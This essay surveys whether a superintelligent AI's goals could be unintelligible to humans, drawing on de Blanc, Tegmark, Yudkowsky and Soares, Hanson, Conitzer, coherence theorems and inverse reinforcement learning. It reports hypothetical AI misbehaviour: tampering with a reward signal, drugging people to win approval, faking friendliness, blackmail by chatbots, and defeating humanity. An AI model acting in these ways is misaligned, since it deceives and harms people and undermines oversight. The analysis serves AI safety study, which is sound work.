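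Häggström breaks the underlying idea into three claims, all of which philosophers dispute: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and learning it would compel the agent to act on it. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that it is true, but accepts that if it is, most of his case for stable goals fails. Like Mulgan, he doesn't think its truth would necessarily save us. He cites a passage where Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that obeyed it would turn all the matter it could into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best one. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people kept the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe was used to maximise pleasure.

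That goal would be a disaster for us, but anyone can understand it. We might not be able to understand Mulgan's cosmic purpose, since it could depend on facts about the universe that no human has grasped. He gives no evidence that such a purpose exists, and doesn't claim to. But his essay shows that, if Kant's side is right about desire, a machine's goal could become unintelligible to us without any fault in the machine.

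Häggström, crediting Armstrong, covers all these views by picturing a machine's final goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the machine reflects. The views differ on where the point could come to rest. It could rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, or none, in which case the goal would keep moving for ever. With a moderate number, people's choice of a starting goal would matter mainly because it determined which resting place the machine reached, and people might not be able to describe that place.

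### When the agent's categories change

A reader who commented on Mulgan's essay objected that Hume did allow knowledge to change desires. If you want a glass of gin and learn that the glass in front of you contains petrol, you no longer want to drink it, but you still want gin. It would be more troubling to learn that gin doesn't exist, because then it would be unclear what your desire was for.

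De Blanc (2011) studies this problem for machines in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of categories in which it represents the world. If the agent's goal is written in those categories and it then replaces them with better ones, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. Its makers then give it quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

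De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the agent's old model of the world to its new one. The utility function *U* gives a number to each state in the old model, and a function φ maps each state in the new model to the corresponding old state. The value of a new state *s* is then *U*(φ(*s*)). If φ gives only probabilities that *s* corresponds to various old states, the agent averages the values of those states, weighted by the probabilities.

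The difficulty is finding φ. De Blanc looks for translations in both directions that make each model imitate the other as closely as possible. For example, if the agent uses the new model to predict what will happen when it moves left, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by translating its situation into the old model, making the prediction there and translating the result back. The two models should also give matching predictions of what the agent will see.

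De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them by small adjustments. The table shows the best result of ten runs. The last column is not from de Blanc's paper. It shows the same translation applied to a different goal, standing in the old third location.

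| Location in the new corridor | Matching location in the old corridor | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the old third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it walks to the fourth location, and it is much less clear that this is right. The third location from the left was also the one next to the right end in the old corridor, but these are different locations in the new one. A programmer who had meant "third from the left" would want the agent in the middle, but nothing in the old model distinguished the two meanings.

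De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take far too much computation for a large model. The method also found several different translations that no small adjustment would improve, so a machine that stopped searching early might end up with a different goal. Even the best translation lost some information. Translating an old location into the new model and back returns the end locations to themselves, but each inner location returns to itself with a probability of only about 0.85. An agent that revised its model many times could lose a little of its goal at each revision.

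Defining the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, would avoid the problem, since the agent's sensors can stay the same while its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because people want the machine to change the world, and a machine whose goal concerns only the signal may tamper with it.

### Tegmark's physics challenge

Tegmark, a physicist, uses this problem to object to Bostrom in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He notes that an intelligent agent has reasons both to keep its goal and to improve its model of the world, and that these can conflict. He imagines a machine whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that souls don't exist. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal we state using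 our present understanding, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

He adds that a machine that understood itself might find its goal banal. Our genes built us to pass them on, and we understand this perfectly well and use contraceptives anyway. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because passing on genes was never something that people's brains represented as a goal and then rejected. Evolution gave them a desire for sex, among other things, and they still have it. A machine whose goal was written into the part of it that evaluates plans would be in a different position. (A trained network may be more like us in this respect.)

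Tegmark's deeper objection is that a final goal may not be well defined. Winning a chess game is well defined because the rules and the time are limited. A goal for the whole future of the universe would have to specify, quantum effects aside, how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, and there may be no end of time. He thinks that, of the goals we could program now, only those stated purely in physical quantities are guaranteed to remain well defined. His examples include maximising entropy, the universe's computing capacity, or the share of its matter that makes up some organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. He sees no reason to think any such goal would be good for us. Humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a machine with such a goal could probably achieve it better without us.

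Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, counts this among four serious challenges to the theory that combines orthogonality with instrumental convergence. He judges the challenges "far from conclusive" but sees them as reasons to be cautious about the theory's predictions. He still considers those predictions the only ones available.

That seems fair, because Tegmark sets the bar for a usable goal too high. Someone who wants tea can make a cup without being able to say which arrangements of particles would count as tea. A vague goal can guide an agent well as long as there are plenty of clear cases. Vagueness becomes a problem when the agent searches for extreme ways to satisfy the goal, because it will then look hard at the unclear cases, as with the tiny paperclips. Tegmark's guarantee for physical goals is also less secure than he suggests.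 De Blanc's temperature goal is stated in physical terms, yet it is the one that breaks down when the physics changes.

If Tegmark were right, the goals most likely to survive would be easy to state. A physicist can explain what it would mean to maximise entropy, for example. Such goals are very different from human ones, but humans can understand them, just as they can understand the paperclip maximiser's goal.

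### An unintelligible goal, an arbitrary one or none

How a change of ontology affects a goal depends on how well the new categories match the old ones. Often they will match well enough. Whatever a superintelligence discovers about physics, it will need to predict what happens to pieces of bent steel wire, so it will probably have some way of picking out ordinary paperclips. Bostrom says in a footnote that an agent might change how it represents its goal to carry it over into a new ontology, and that is probably a sufficient answer for cases like this.

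"Human" is harder to translate. Suppose a machine's goal is to have as many humans as possible, and its new model contains living bodies, scanned brains running as software, and every stage between them. Several translations of "human" might include everyone alive today but differ on which of the other cases count. The machine's original goal wouldn't determine which translation to use, so its choice would be arbitrary, but we could understand the resulting goal once we knew which one it had picked. The choice would also matter enormously, because if software counts, the most efficient way to have more humans may be to replace the existing ones with computers.

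A machine could lose its goal if nothing in its new model corresponded to the old category. If the machine in Tegmark's example became certain that there were no souls, every outcome would have the same value for it, and it would have no reason to do anything, including gather resources. But a careful reasoner is rarely certain. If the machine thought there was one chance in a billion that souls existed, its goal would still favour whatever would help them in that case, and it might devote all its resources to that possibility. People could state its goal and still find its behaviour baffling. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on the LessWrong wiki, mentions another harmless outcome, in which the machine can no longer comprehend the world. That is unlikely for a superintelligence that changed its model because the new one made better predictions.

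The new goal would become unintelligible only if we could not understand the translation φ. Anyone who understands both *U* and φ understands the new goal, because it is one applied after the other. But a superintelligence might sort the world by features we have no concepts for, and then we could not follow φ. We would probably still recognise the goal in familiar cases, where the machine would go on making what we call paperclips. In unfamiliar cases, it would accept some objects and reject others for no reason we could see. Nobody has shown that this would happen. De Blanc's corridor shows, on a very small scale, how a goal can become ambiguous, so there is better support for the worry that the new goal would be arbitrary than for the worry that it would be unintelligible.

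An agent that expected its model of the world to change would have a reason to decide beforehand how to translate its goal, while it still had the old goal to judge by. De Blanc suggests that programmers could do this before they turn the agent on, by specifying the goal in one ontology they understand and having it translated into all the others. They would need to list the other ontologies first, and a superintelligence's best theory of the world may well be one that nobody had listed. They would also need to understand the first ontology. De Blanc notes that people can expect to understand an ontology they designed, but not one that an agent has learned from experience, as a trained network does from the beginning.

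## Arguments from evolution, animals and chess machines

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so people usually reason about one by comparing it to something they have observed, such as an animal, a chess program or their own species. Some of these comparisons give us reason to expect that a superintelligence's goals would surprise us. That doesn't mean we couldn't understand them, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

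### Aliens and bug-eyed monsters

Bostrom writes that an AI's motives could be less human-like than a space alien's, because the alien would have evolved. It would not be surprising, then, if the alien cared about food, air, temperature, injury, predators and its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of this for its own sake. A giant insect that wants a mate is more like us than a machine whose goal is to count sand, even though the artist who drew the bug-eyed monster was wrong to make it attracted to women.

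Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, discuss the same magazine covers in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They trace the artist's mistake to the way people predict one another, which is to imagine being the other person. This works well between two human brains. The artist imagined being the monster and went on finding the woman attractive. (The covers never showed men carrying off scantily clad giant bugs.)

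Yudkowsky and Soares are less confident than Bostrom that evolution would make aliens familiar. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they guess that empathy began as a shortcut. Our ancestors used their own brains as a model to predict other apes, and came to feel some of what they were modelling, which would explain why we wince when somebody drops a rock on their toe. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved instincts that track kinship exactly, and might never have developed a general kindness. An AI doesn't start with a body or brain like ours, so it must learn about pain without this shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a robot arm, which works without the blood that a human arm needs.

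This comparison is about whether an AI's goals would be human-like, and provides little evidence about whether they would be intelligible. We can state every motive on Bostrom's list, as well as the goal of favouring relatives in exact proportion to shared genes. Bostrom's claim is also only about what an AI *could* be like. What a real one would be like depends on how people make it. The comparison with aliens is weak here because companies begin making a language model by training it on trillions of words, most of them written by people, and an alien would have had no exposure to human writing.

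### Ice cream and sucralose

Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate argument about the AI systems that people actually train, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out. Prehistoric humans who looked for energy-rich food were more likely to survive and have children. But natural selection gave them a liking for the taste of sugar, which at the time came with energy, rather than a desire for energy itself. When people later gained control over their food, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy.

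Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go the same way. Developers can't put a desire to help people directly into a model, so they train it on outward signs, such as whether people express approval of its answers. The model might come to want something else that accompanied approval during training. With more power, it might drug people to get them to express happiness, or satisfy some odd preference by doing something as different from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

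In the book's best-known example, an alien who had studied human evolution would predict that we would want to eat bear fat with honey and salt, but we buy ice cream instead. Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) describes trying the recipe and finding it surprisingly good. Six tasters scored it against ice cream, and the results are in the discussion under a repost, *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes, to prove a point*. Both foods averaged 8.5. Three people preferred the ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one gave both full marks.

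Six tasters are too few to settle much, but their scores suggest that the alien would have been right about fat, sugar and salt and wrong only about the dish. One commenter thought even the dish was predictable, since cows are easier to farm than bears and cream is easier to digest than pure fat. Others replied that such explanations are easy to find afterwards, and that the alien would have needed to know a great deal about life on Earth. How well anyone can predict a goal from its origins therefore depends on how detailed the prediction must be. With AI, the details may matter a lot. A developer who correctly foresaw that a model would want "something to do with approval" still wouldn't know whether it would help people or drug them.

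These tastes are easy to understand now, even though they were surprising. Nobody could have predicted ice cream a million years ago, but anyone can now see that a child likes it and predict what the child will do when the ice cream van arrives. Similarly, in the book's example of the peacock's tail, a peahen's preference for large, colourful tails is not a human goal, but biologists can describe it and use it to predict which males will mate. The argument from evolution therefore supports the claim that a trained system could have a goal its makers neither intended nor foresaw, but it gives no example of a goal that humans could not understand once they encountered it.

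### Does the argument prove too much?

The economist Robin Hanson replied on the day the book came out with *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He objects that the argument applies to any descendants who differ from us, not just to AI. Culture and natural selection will keep changing people. If we can't predict what changed minds will want, and minds with unpredictable wants will kill whoever is weaker, we should be just as afraid of our own descendants. Some people told Hanson that AI would change faster. He answered that human culture changes quickly too, and that he didn't see why elapsed time should matter more than the number of events the creatures live through.

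One commenter replied that random changes to a car engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, but this doesn't mean engineers can never improve it. Similarly, people who care about their children's values can try to pass those values on. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that selection starting from humans will probably produce modified humans, not something alien. These replies work well for the next few generations but less well for the distant future, where Hanson may be right that we can't predict our descendants' values either.

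Hanson also suspects that an AI's past training tells us something about what it will want later, and that people can influence it after the beginning. He thinks there might be a long period in which people watch how AI systems behave and reward them accordingly. If so, people could discover a goal they hadn't foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this kind of hope by arguing that methods tested on weak systems must work the first time they are used on a system strong enough to kill everyone.

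Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, question whether there will be such a sharp line. They note that Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can still find and correct problems. That would give people time to study a system's goals, though they might still misinterpret them.

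### Genes and parameters

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that natural selection acts on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts every number in the network directly. Human evolution was therefore more like designing a training procedure than training a network, so it is unsurprising that its results were hard to foresee.

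Barnett and colleagues think a child's upbringing is a closer comparison. If everyone in a culture regards lending money at interest as immoral, a child who grows up there will very probably agree. Forum user S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, objects that the same reasoning fails for extramarital sex. The objection is fair, since plenty of people have had affairs in societies that condemned them. Upbringing may be better at teaching people what to call wrong than at removing the desire to do it. Children also start with human brains, which an AI does not have.

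In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ in this way but draw the opposite conclusion. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, from which it has to produce an entire brain. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. Genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve this, whereas a complete guide to faking friendship would not have fitted in the genome. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could produce an AI that talks like a friend without being one.

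The two conclusions are more compatible than they look. Barnett and colleagues may be right that gradient descent ties a network's behaviour closely to its training examples, because it acts directly on the whole network. But the network could still either be friendly or only imitate friendliness very well, and we can't determine which by reasoning about genomes.

Developers can also present a model with a temptation and train it to resist. Quintin Pope (2023) notes in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that natural selection could not do this with ice cream, because there was none in the ancestral environment. But developers can only train against temptations they know about, and a superintelligence might have options that nobody has thought of.

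*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* replies to Yudkowsky and Soares by comparing training to breeding animals instead of to evolution in the wild. Breeders choose the animals that come closest to what they want, which is more like what AI companies do than natural selection is. This has worked fairly well with dogs. But breeders see only how a dog looks and behaves, and they have never had to worry that a dog understood the selection process and was behaving so as to be chosen. They have also never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

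### Learning from human text

Another difference from evolution bears more directly on whether humans could state an AI's goals. For nearly all of human history, nobody had the concept of reproductive fitness, so nobody could have the goal of maximising it. Companies first train language models to predict human text, and then to give good answers or complete tasks. By the time this later training begins, a model can already use words such as "honest", "helpful" and "happy" competently. Pope similarly argues that AI systems come into direct contact with human values during training. If the later training gives the model a goal, it may build that goal from human concepts the model already has, and humans could then state it.

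Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this early training makes a model human-like. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar without getting drunk herself. If she did get drunk, she would confuse one person with another and her predictions would get worse. Similarly, a model can predict what an angry or kind person will write without being angry or kind itself.

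The example is a good one against the idea that predicting people requires being like them. It is less helpful about what the model is like instead. The actress had a character and goals of her own before she walked into the bar, and she goes home afterwards. A neural network starts as random numbers and has no life offstage, so any goals it has must come from its training, and much of that training consists of human writing. (Barnett and colleagues add that the misbehaviour of current chatbots, such as blackmail, looks human.)

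The actress example does not show that the model's goals would be unintelligible. To predict the drunks, she needs an excellent understanding of drunkenness. A model that predicts people well needs a similar understanding of human concerns in general, so its goals could use those concepts. This is a reason to expect intelligible goals but not a proof, because the network may also represent features of text or of the world that no human has named, and its goals could depend on those. An unfamiliar goal would also not have to be dangerous, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues about AI systems with alien motives.

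### Rats, ants and people

Some writers think the gap in intelligence matters more than where the goals come from. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen after machines surpassed human intelligence, and he compared it to the rise of humankind. *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden, 2010) takes this to imply that we could no more expect to understand such a machine than we could expect a rat to understand justice, number theory or public transportation.

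An obvious reply is that humans, unlike rats, have language. People can define new terms, write them down and teach them to others, and they use notation to think thoughts that they couldn't hold in their heads. Roden discusses critics such as the philosopher Andy Clark, who regards pen-and-paper calculation as part of a person's thinking. On that view, human thought has no fixed form, so it is hard to say where its limits lie. This reply weakens the comparison considerably, since a creature with general concepts can extend its understanding in ways a rat can't. But it doesn't show that humans could eventually understand everything.

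Vinge's comparison also mixes goals with the means of achieving them, since public transportation is a means. A rat that realised commuters wanted food and a warm place to sleep would know a good part of their goals, even if it never understood public transportation. Justice is a better example of a goal beyond the rat's understanding, because people sometimes pursue it for its own sake.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses a wider gap, the one between ants and humans. Humans can't give an example of an option that no human could think of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* he imagines that ants had somehow got humans to serve them. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. Seven short memoirs by these humans describe different ways the arrangement might work.

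| Memoir | What the humans do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate tasks only, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | Ants die in large numbers, and the humans don't know what to do |
| 2 | Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies |
| 3 | Study the world in their free time, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus, and the colonies still collapse |
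| 4 | Tell the ants what they have learned, but never intervene | They can't explain infectious disease to an ant |
| 5 | Use their science, but only through actions that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the ant hill and its surroundings unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect ants that can never leave Earth |
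| 7 | What the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light |

In the second memoir, the ants could have known that the humans' goal was to kill anteaters, but they could not have foreseen a farm, or understood it even afterwards. Conitzer contrasts this with stories about paperclips, where readers feel that they should have seen the disaster coming. He suggests that if a superintelligence harmed us, we might never be able to know what had happened. That could be true even if we had written its goal ourselves.

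The last memoir raises a different problem, which is that an ant that could have an opinion about travelling at nearly the speed of light would have to be very unlike an ant. Conitzer doubts that there is a meaningful answer to what the ants would want. A machine that served human wishes could likewise reach situations that those wishes don't cover.

Conitzer lists several places where the comparison fails. Ants could never have arranged any of this, and humans and ants both evolved, while people make AI. He thinks these differences don't matter for his purpose, which is to show what success would look like, not how to achieve it. Language is again the difference that matters most for intelligibility. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that language and culture, perhaps with help from AI, will let human understanding keep growing. But he points out that this growth would have to leave nothing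 important permanently beyond us, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. As possible evidence against it, he mentions that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century.

That example could equally support the other side. Physicists can write quantum theory down and use it to make extremely accurate predictions, whether or not they find it intuitive. If humans could also write down a superintelligence's goal and use it to make accurate predictions, the goal would be intelligible in the sense that matters for Bostrom's argument, however strange it seemed.

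### Knowing the goal without knowing the moves

Vinge had run into the problem earlier as a fiction writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

People can know a chess program's goal without being able to predict its moves. If you could foresee every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by copying them. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to foresee its moves, but they still knew that it would try to win. Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can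 confidently predict that you will arrive there without being able to predict a single turn.

Arbital makes this more precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are then the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you have probably missed something and your position is worse than you believed, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, you can probably expect to win sooner. Knowing Deep Blue's goal and skill therefore gives you information that your guesses about individual moves don't contain.

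Predicting what a capable agent will bring about requires knowing its goal. Yudkowsky says he can predict Garry Kasparov's victories because he knows and understands what Kasparov is trying to achieve. If you got into a stranger's car without knowing the destination, the driver's excellent knowledge of the city wouldn't help you predict where you would end up. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Stockfish to argue that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, even though nobody can say how. But people wrote the rules of chess, and those rules define what counts as winning. For a superintelligence with an unknown goal, the comparison supports only the prediction that it will probably get what it wants. To conclude that humans would lose, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that what it wants conflicts with human survival, which requires something like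 Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

Arbital suggests two ways to reason about a machine whose goals we don't know. If we found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for. We could also look for a short description that fitted everything the machine had done so far, and expect its future behavior to fit too. The guess about the cables requires only physics, but the second method works only if a short description exists in our concepts.

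### Neither a person nor a lawnmower

In 1989, Kasparov told an interviewer that the idea of a computer becoming world champion was ridiculous, because a machine would always remain a machine and chess needed intuition and imagination. In 1996, Deep Blue surprised him with a pawn sacrifice that he described as "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won their match that year, partly by working out the program's priorities and avoiding positions that gave it something definite to aim at, but lost the rematch a year later.

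Yudkowsky and Soares use this story to illustrate what they call mechanomorphism, the mistake of assuming that an AI must behave like a "mere machine". Deep Blue had no intuition and no love of chess, and it didn't need the passion that a human needs to play well. It judged positions crudely but looked very far ahead, and it chose moves because they won, including some that a human would call inspired.

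They warn equally against anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism, and they reject bad arguments of both kinds even when they agree with the conclusion. It is anthropomorphic to predict that AI systems will turn on us out of anger at having worked without pay. It is mechanomorphic to predict that an AI will carry on with its task like a runaway lawnmower, never realising that people wanted something else. A system that is good at predicting the world will know what people meant, even if it doesn't care. The film *The Matrix* makes both mistakes, because it portrays its machines as emotionless but also as disgusted by human emotions.

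The paired warning doesn't support any particular forecast of what an AI would want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange preferences and indifference to humanity, but they need separate evidence for this, such as the argument from evolution. They advise examining how an AI is made and how it behaves. They also recommend care with biological analogies, because gradient descent differs so much from natural selection. The same caution applies to the ice cream example.

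## What can be proved about goals inferred from behaviour

Some claims about an unknown agent's goals rest on mathematical proof rather than analogy. Each proof assumes something about the agent, such as that its preferences are consistent or that it chooses rationally. The mathematics is seldom disputed, but it is less clear whether a superintelligence would meet the assumptions and, even if it did, how much anyone would then know about what it wants.

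### The case for a utility function

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. They considered choices between lotteries, meaning options that can lead to several outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
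- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for it as B.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + …, where *p*₁ is the probability of outcome *o*₁, and so on. Only the zero point and the unit of *u* are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale.

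The theorem does not establish whether any real agent meets its conditions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks whether sufficiently advanced artificial agents will meet them. Yudkowsky asks, in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics.

The usual answer is the money-pump argument. Suppose an agent has intransitive preferences: it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. Starting with a cup of tea, it pays a penny to swap the tea for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. It has its tea back but is three pence poorer, and a trader could repeat the cycle until the agent had no money left. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* explains the general idea using dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another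 one never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. Here, keeping the tea dominates making the three swaps. The argument's conclusion is that a very capable agent will act as if it were maximising a utility function, since it would presumably avoid such losses.

Harris's *Summary*, an outline of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, divides this reasoning into three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict agents that do so. Bales concludes that the argument fails. Even the first claim depends on circumstances, because an agent with circular preferences loses nothing if nobody offers it the series of trades that would exploit them.

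Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the second claim. According to the paper, people often cite theorems that supposedly show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility, but no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, derives a utility function from the four conditions and doesn't involve dominated strategies.

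Completeness is the easiest condition to doubt. An agent might prefer an intact rare book to the same book with a small tear, but have no preference between a painting and the book in either state. No utility function fits this agent, because the intact book and the torn one would both need the same utility as the painting. The agent could lose out by swapping the intact book for the painting and then the painting for the torn book. But it can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

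A commenter under *There are no coherence theorems* replied that critics need a more compelling case against completeness than this. The reply has some merit, because once the agent has given up the intact book, its rule makes it refuse the torn one, just as it would if it had preferred the painting all along. As the agent turns down more options, its choices will look more like those of an agent with complete preferences.

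### A function that fits any behaviour

Even if the money-pump argument works and we know that a machine maximises some utility function, we still know almost nothing about what it will do. For a robot that only twitches, we can write a function that gives 1 to the exact series of twitches it made and 0 to every other possible history. The robot has maximised this function. We can write a similar function for a robot that does anything else, such as curing malaria. Coherence is therefore consistent with any behaviour, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out.

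*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's main objection as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

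The same trick can make the agent with circular preferences consistent. We assumed that the tea it ended up with was the same outcome as the tea it started with. If the agent instead distinguishes "tea I have had all along" from "tea I have just got in exchange for coffee", its preferences need not be circular, and it may have paid three pence for swaps it enjoyed. Whether an agent is inconsistent therefore depends on which outcomes count as the same for it.

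Anyone can state the twitching robot's supposed goal, which is to do exactly what it did. But the goal isn't intelligible in the sense that matters here, because we can only write the function after watching the robot, so we can't use it to predict anything.

Defenders can respond by limiting what a utility function may depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) does this by assuming that the agent cares only about the state of the world at some final time. Suppose a delivery robot can enter a yard by the north or south gate and then leave its parcel at either of two houses. It chooses the first house whenever it enters from the north and the second whenever it enters from the south. No utility function that depends only on where the parcel ends up can make both choices strictly better than the alternatives. So if we know that a robot cares only about where the parcel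 ends up, and we see it enter from the north and choose the first house, we can predict that it will also choose the first house when it enters from the south.

That is a real prediction, but most of it comes from assuming which features of the world the robot's utility function could depend on. Such assumptions are easy to make about delivery robots. We would also have to make one about a superintelligence, and we could choose only from features we have noticed.

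Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a more modest conclusion, that coherence arguments give a reason to expect advanced AI to become more goal-directed. A system is goal-directed in Grace's sense if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A system with conflicting aims, for example, will spend effort undoing its own work, like a company in which one department hires people and another dismisses them. Both the system and its owners therefore have a reason to remove the conflict.

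This seems right for a system that already has some preferences about outcomes, and it gives some support to the claim that a superintelligence would have goals. But the pressure would apply equally to a system whose goal we had no words for, so it is not evidence either way about whether we could state the goal. Finding out how consistent today's models are requires experiments.

### Working backwards from choices

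In reinforcement learning, people give a program a reward function, which scores what happens, and the program learns to behave in ways that score well. In inverse reinforcement learning, people start from the behaviour and try to infer the reward function. For example, they could use drivers' routes to estimate how much the drivers mind tolls, traffic and steep hills. If the method worked on any agent, people could use it to discover a superintelligence's goal from its behaviour alone.

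The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that the same behaviour can fit many different goals, even if the agent is perfectly rational. A reward function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because every action scores the same. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. That ambiguity is harmless, but others are not. A woman who walks past a bakery on her way to work may like the smell of bread or just be taking the shortest route.

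We can often settle such cases by watching the agent in a different situation, for example after the bakery has moved. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a further ambiguity that more watching may not remove. It arises because people are not fully rational, so we have to work out how they choose as well as what they want. Many methods assume that people make random mistakes, and that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and if we assume that errors are random, we will take a repeated mistake for a preference.

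Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. They suppose that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, π, and only needs to find a pair for which *p*(*R*) = π. Their first theorem is that a suitable planner exists for every reward function. The one-line proof is that there is always a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

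A single choice is enough to show the problem. A machine has two buttons in front of it. The left one makes a paperclip and the right one makes a staple, and the machine presses the left one. At least three accounts fit:

| Account of the machine | Value of a paperclip | Value of a staple | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational maximiser of *R* | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest value |
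| Perfect minimiser of the opposite function, −*R* | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest value |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Presses the left button whatever the values |

On the second account, the machine prefers staples but always presses the wrong button for getting them. We could try to rule out the third account, that the machine has a habit of pressing left, by swapping the buttons. But if the machine then pressed the right button, we could revise the account to a habit of pressing whichever button makes a paperclip.

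Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, scientists' usual policy of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't help to choose between the two accounts. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Putting a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward function turns the first account into the second, so the two programs are almost equally long, even though most people would say that the first account is obviously simpler.

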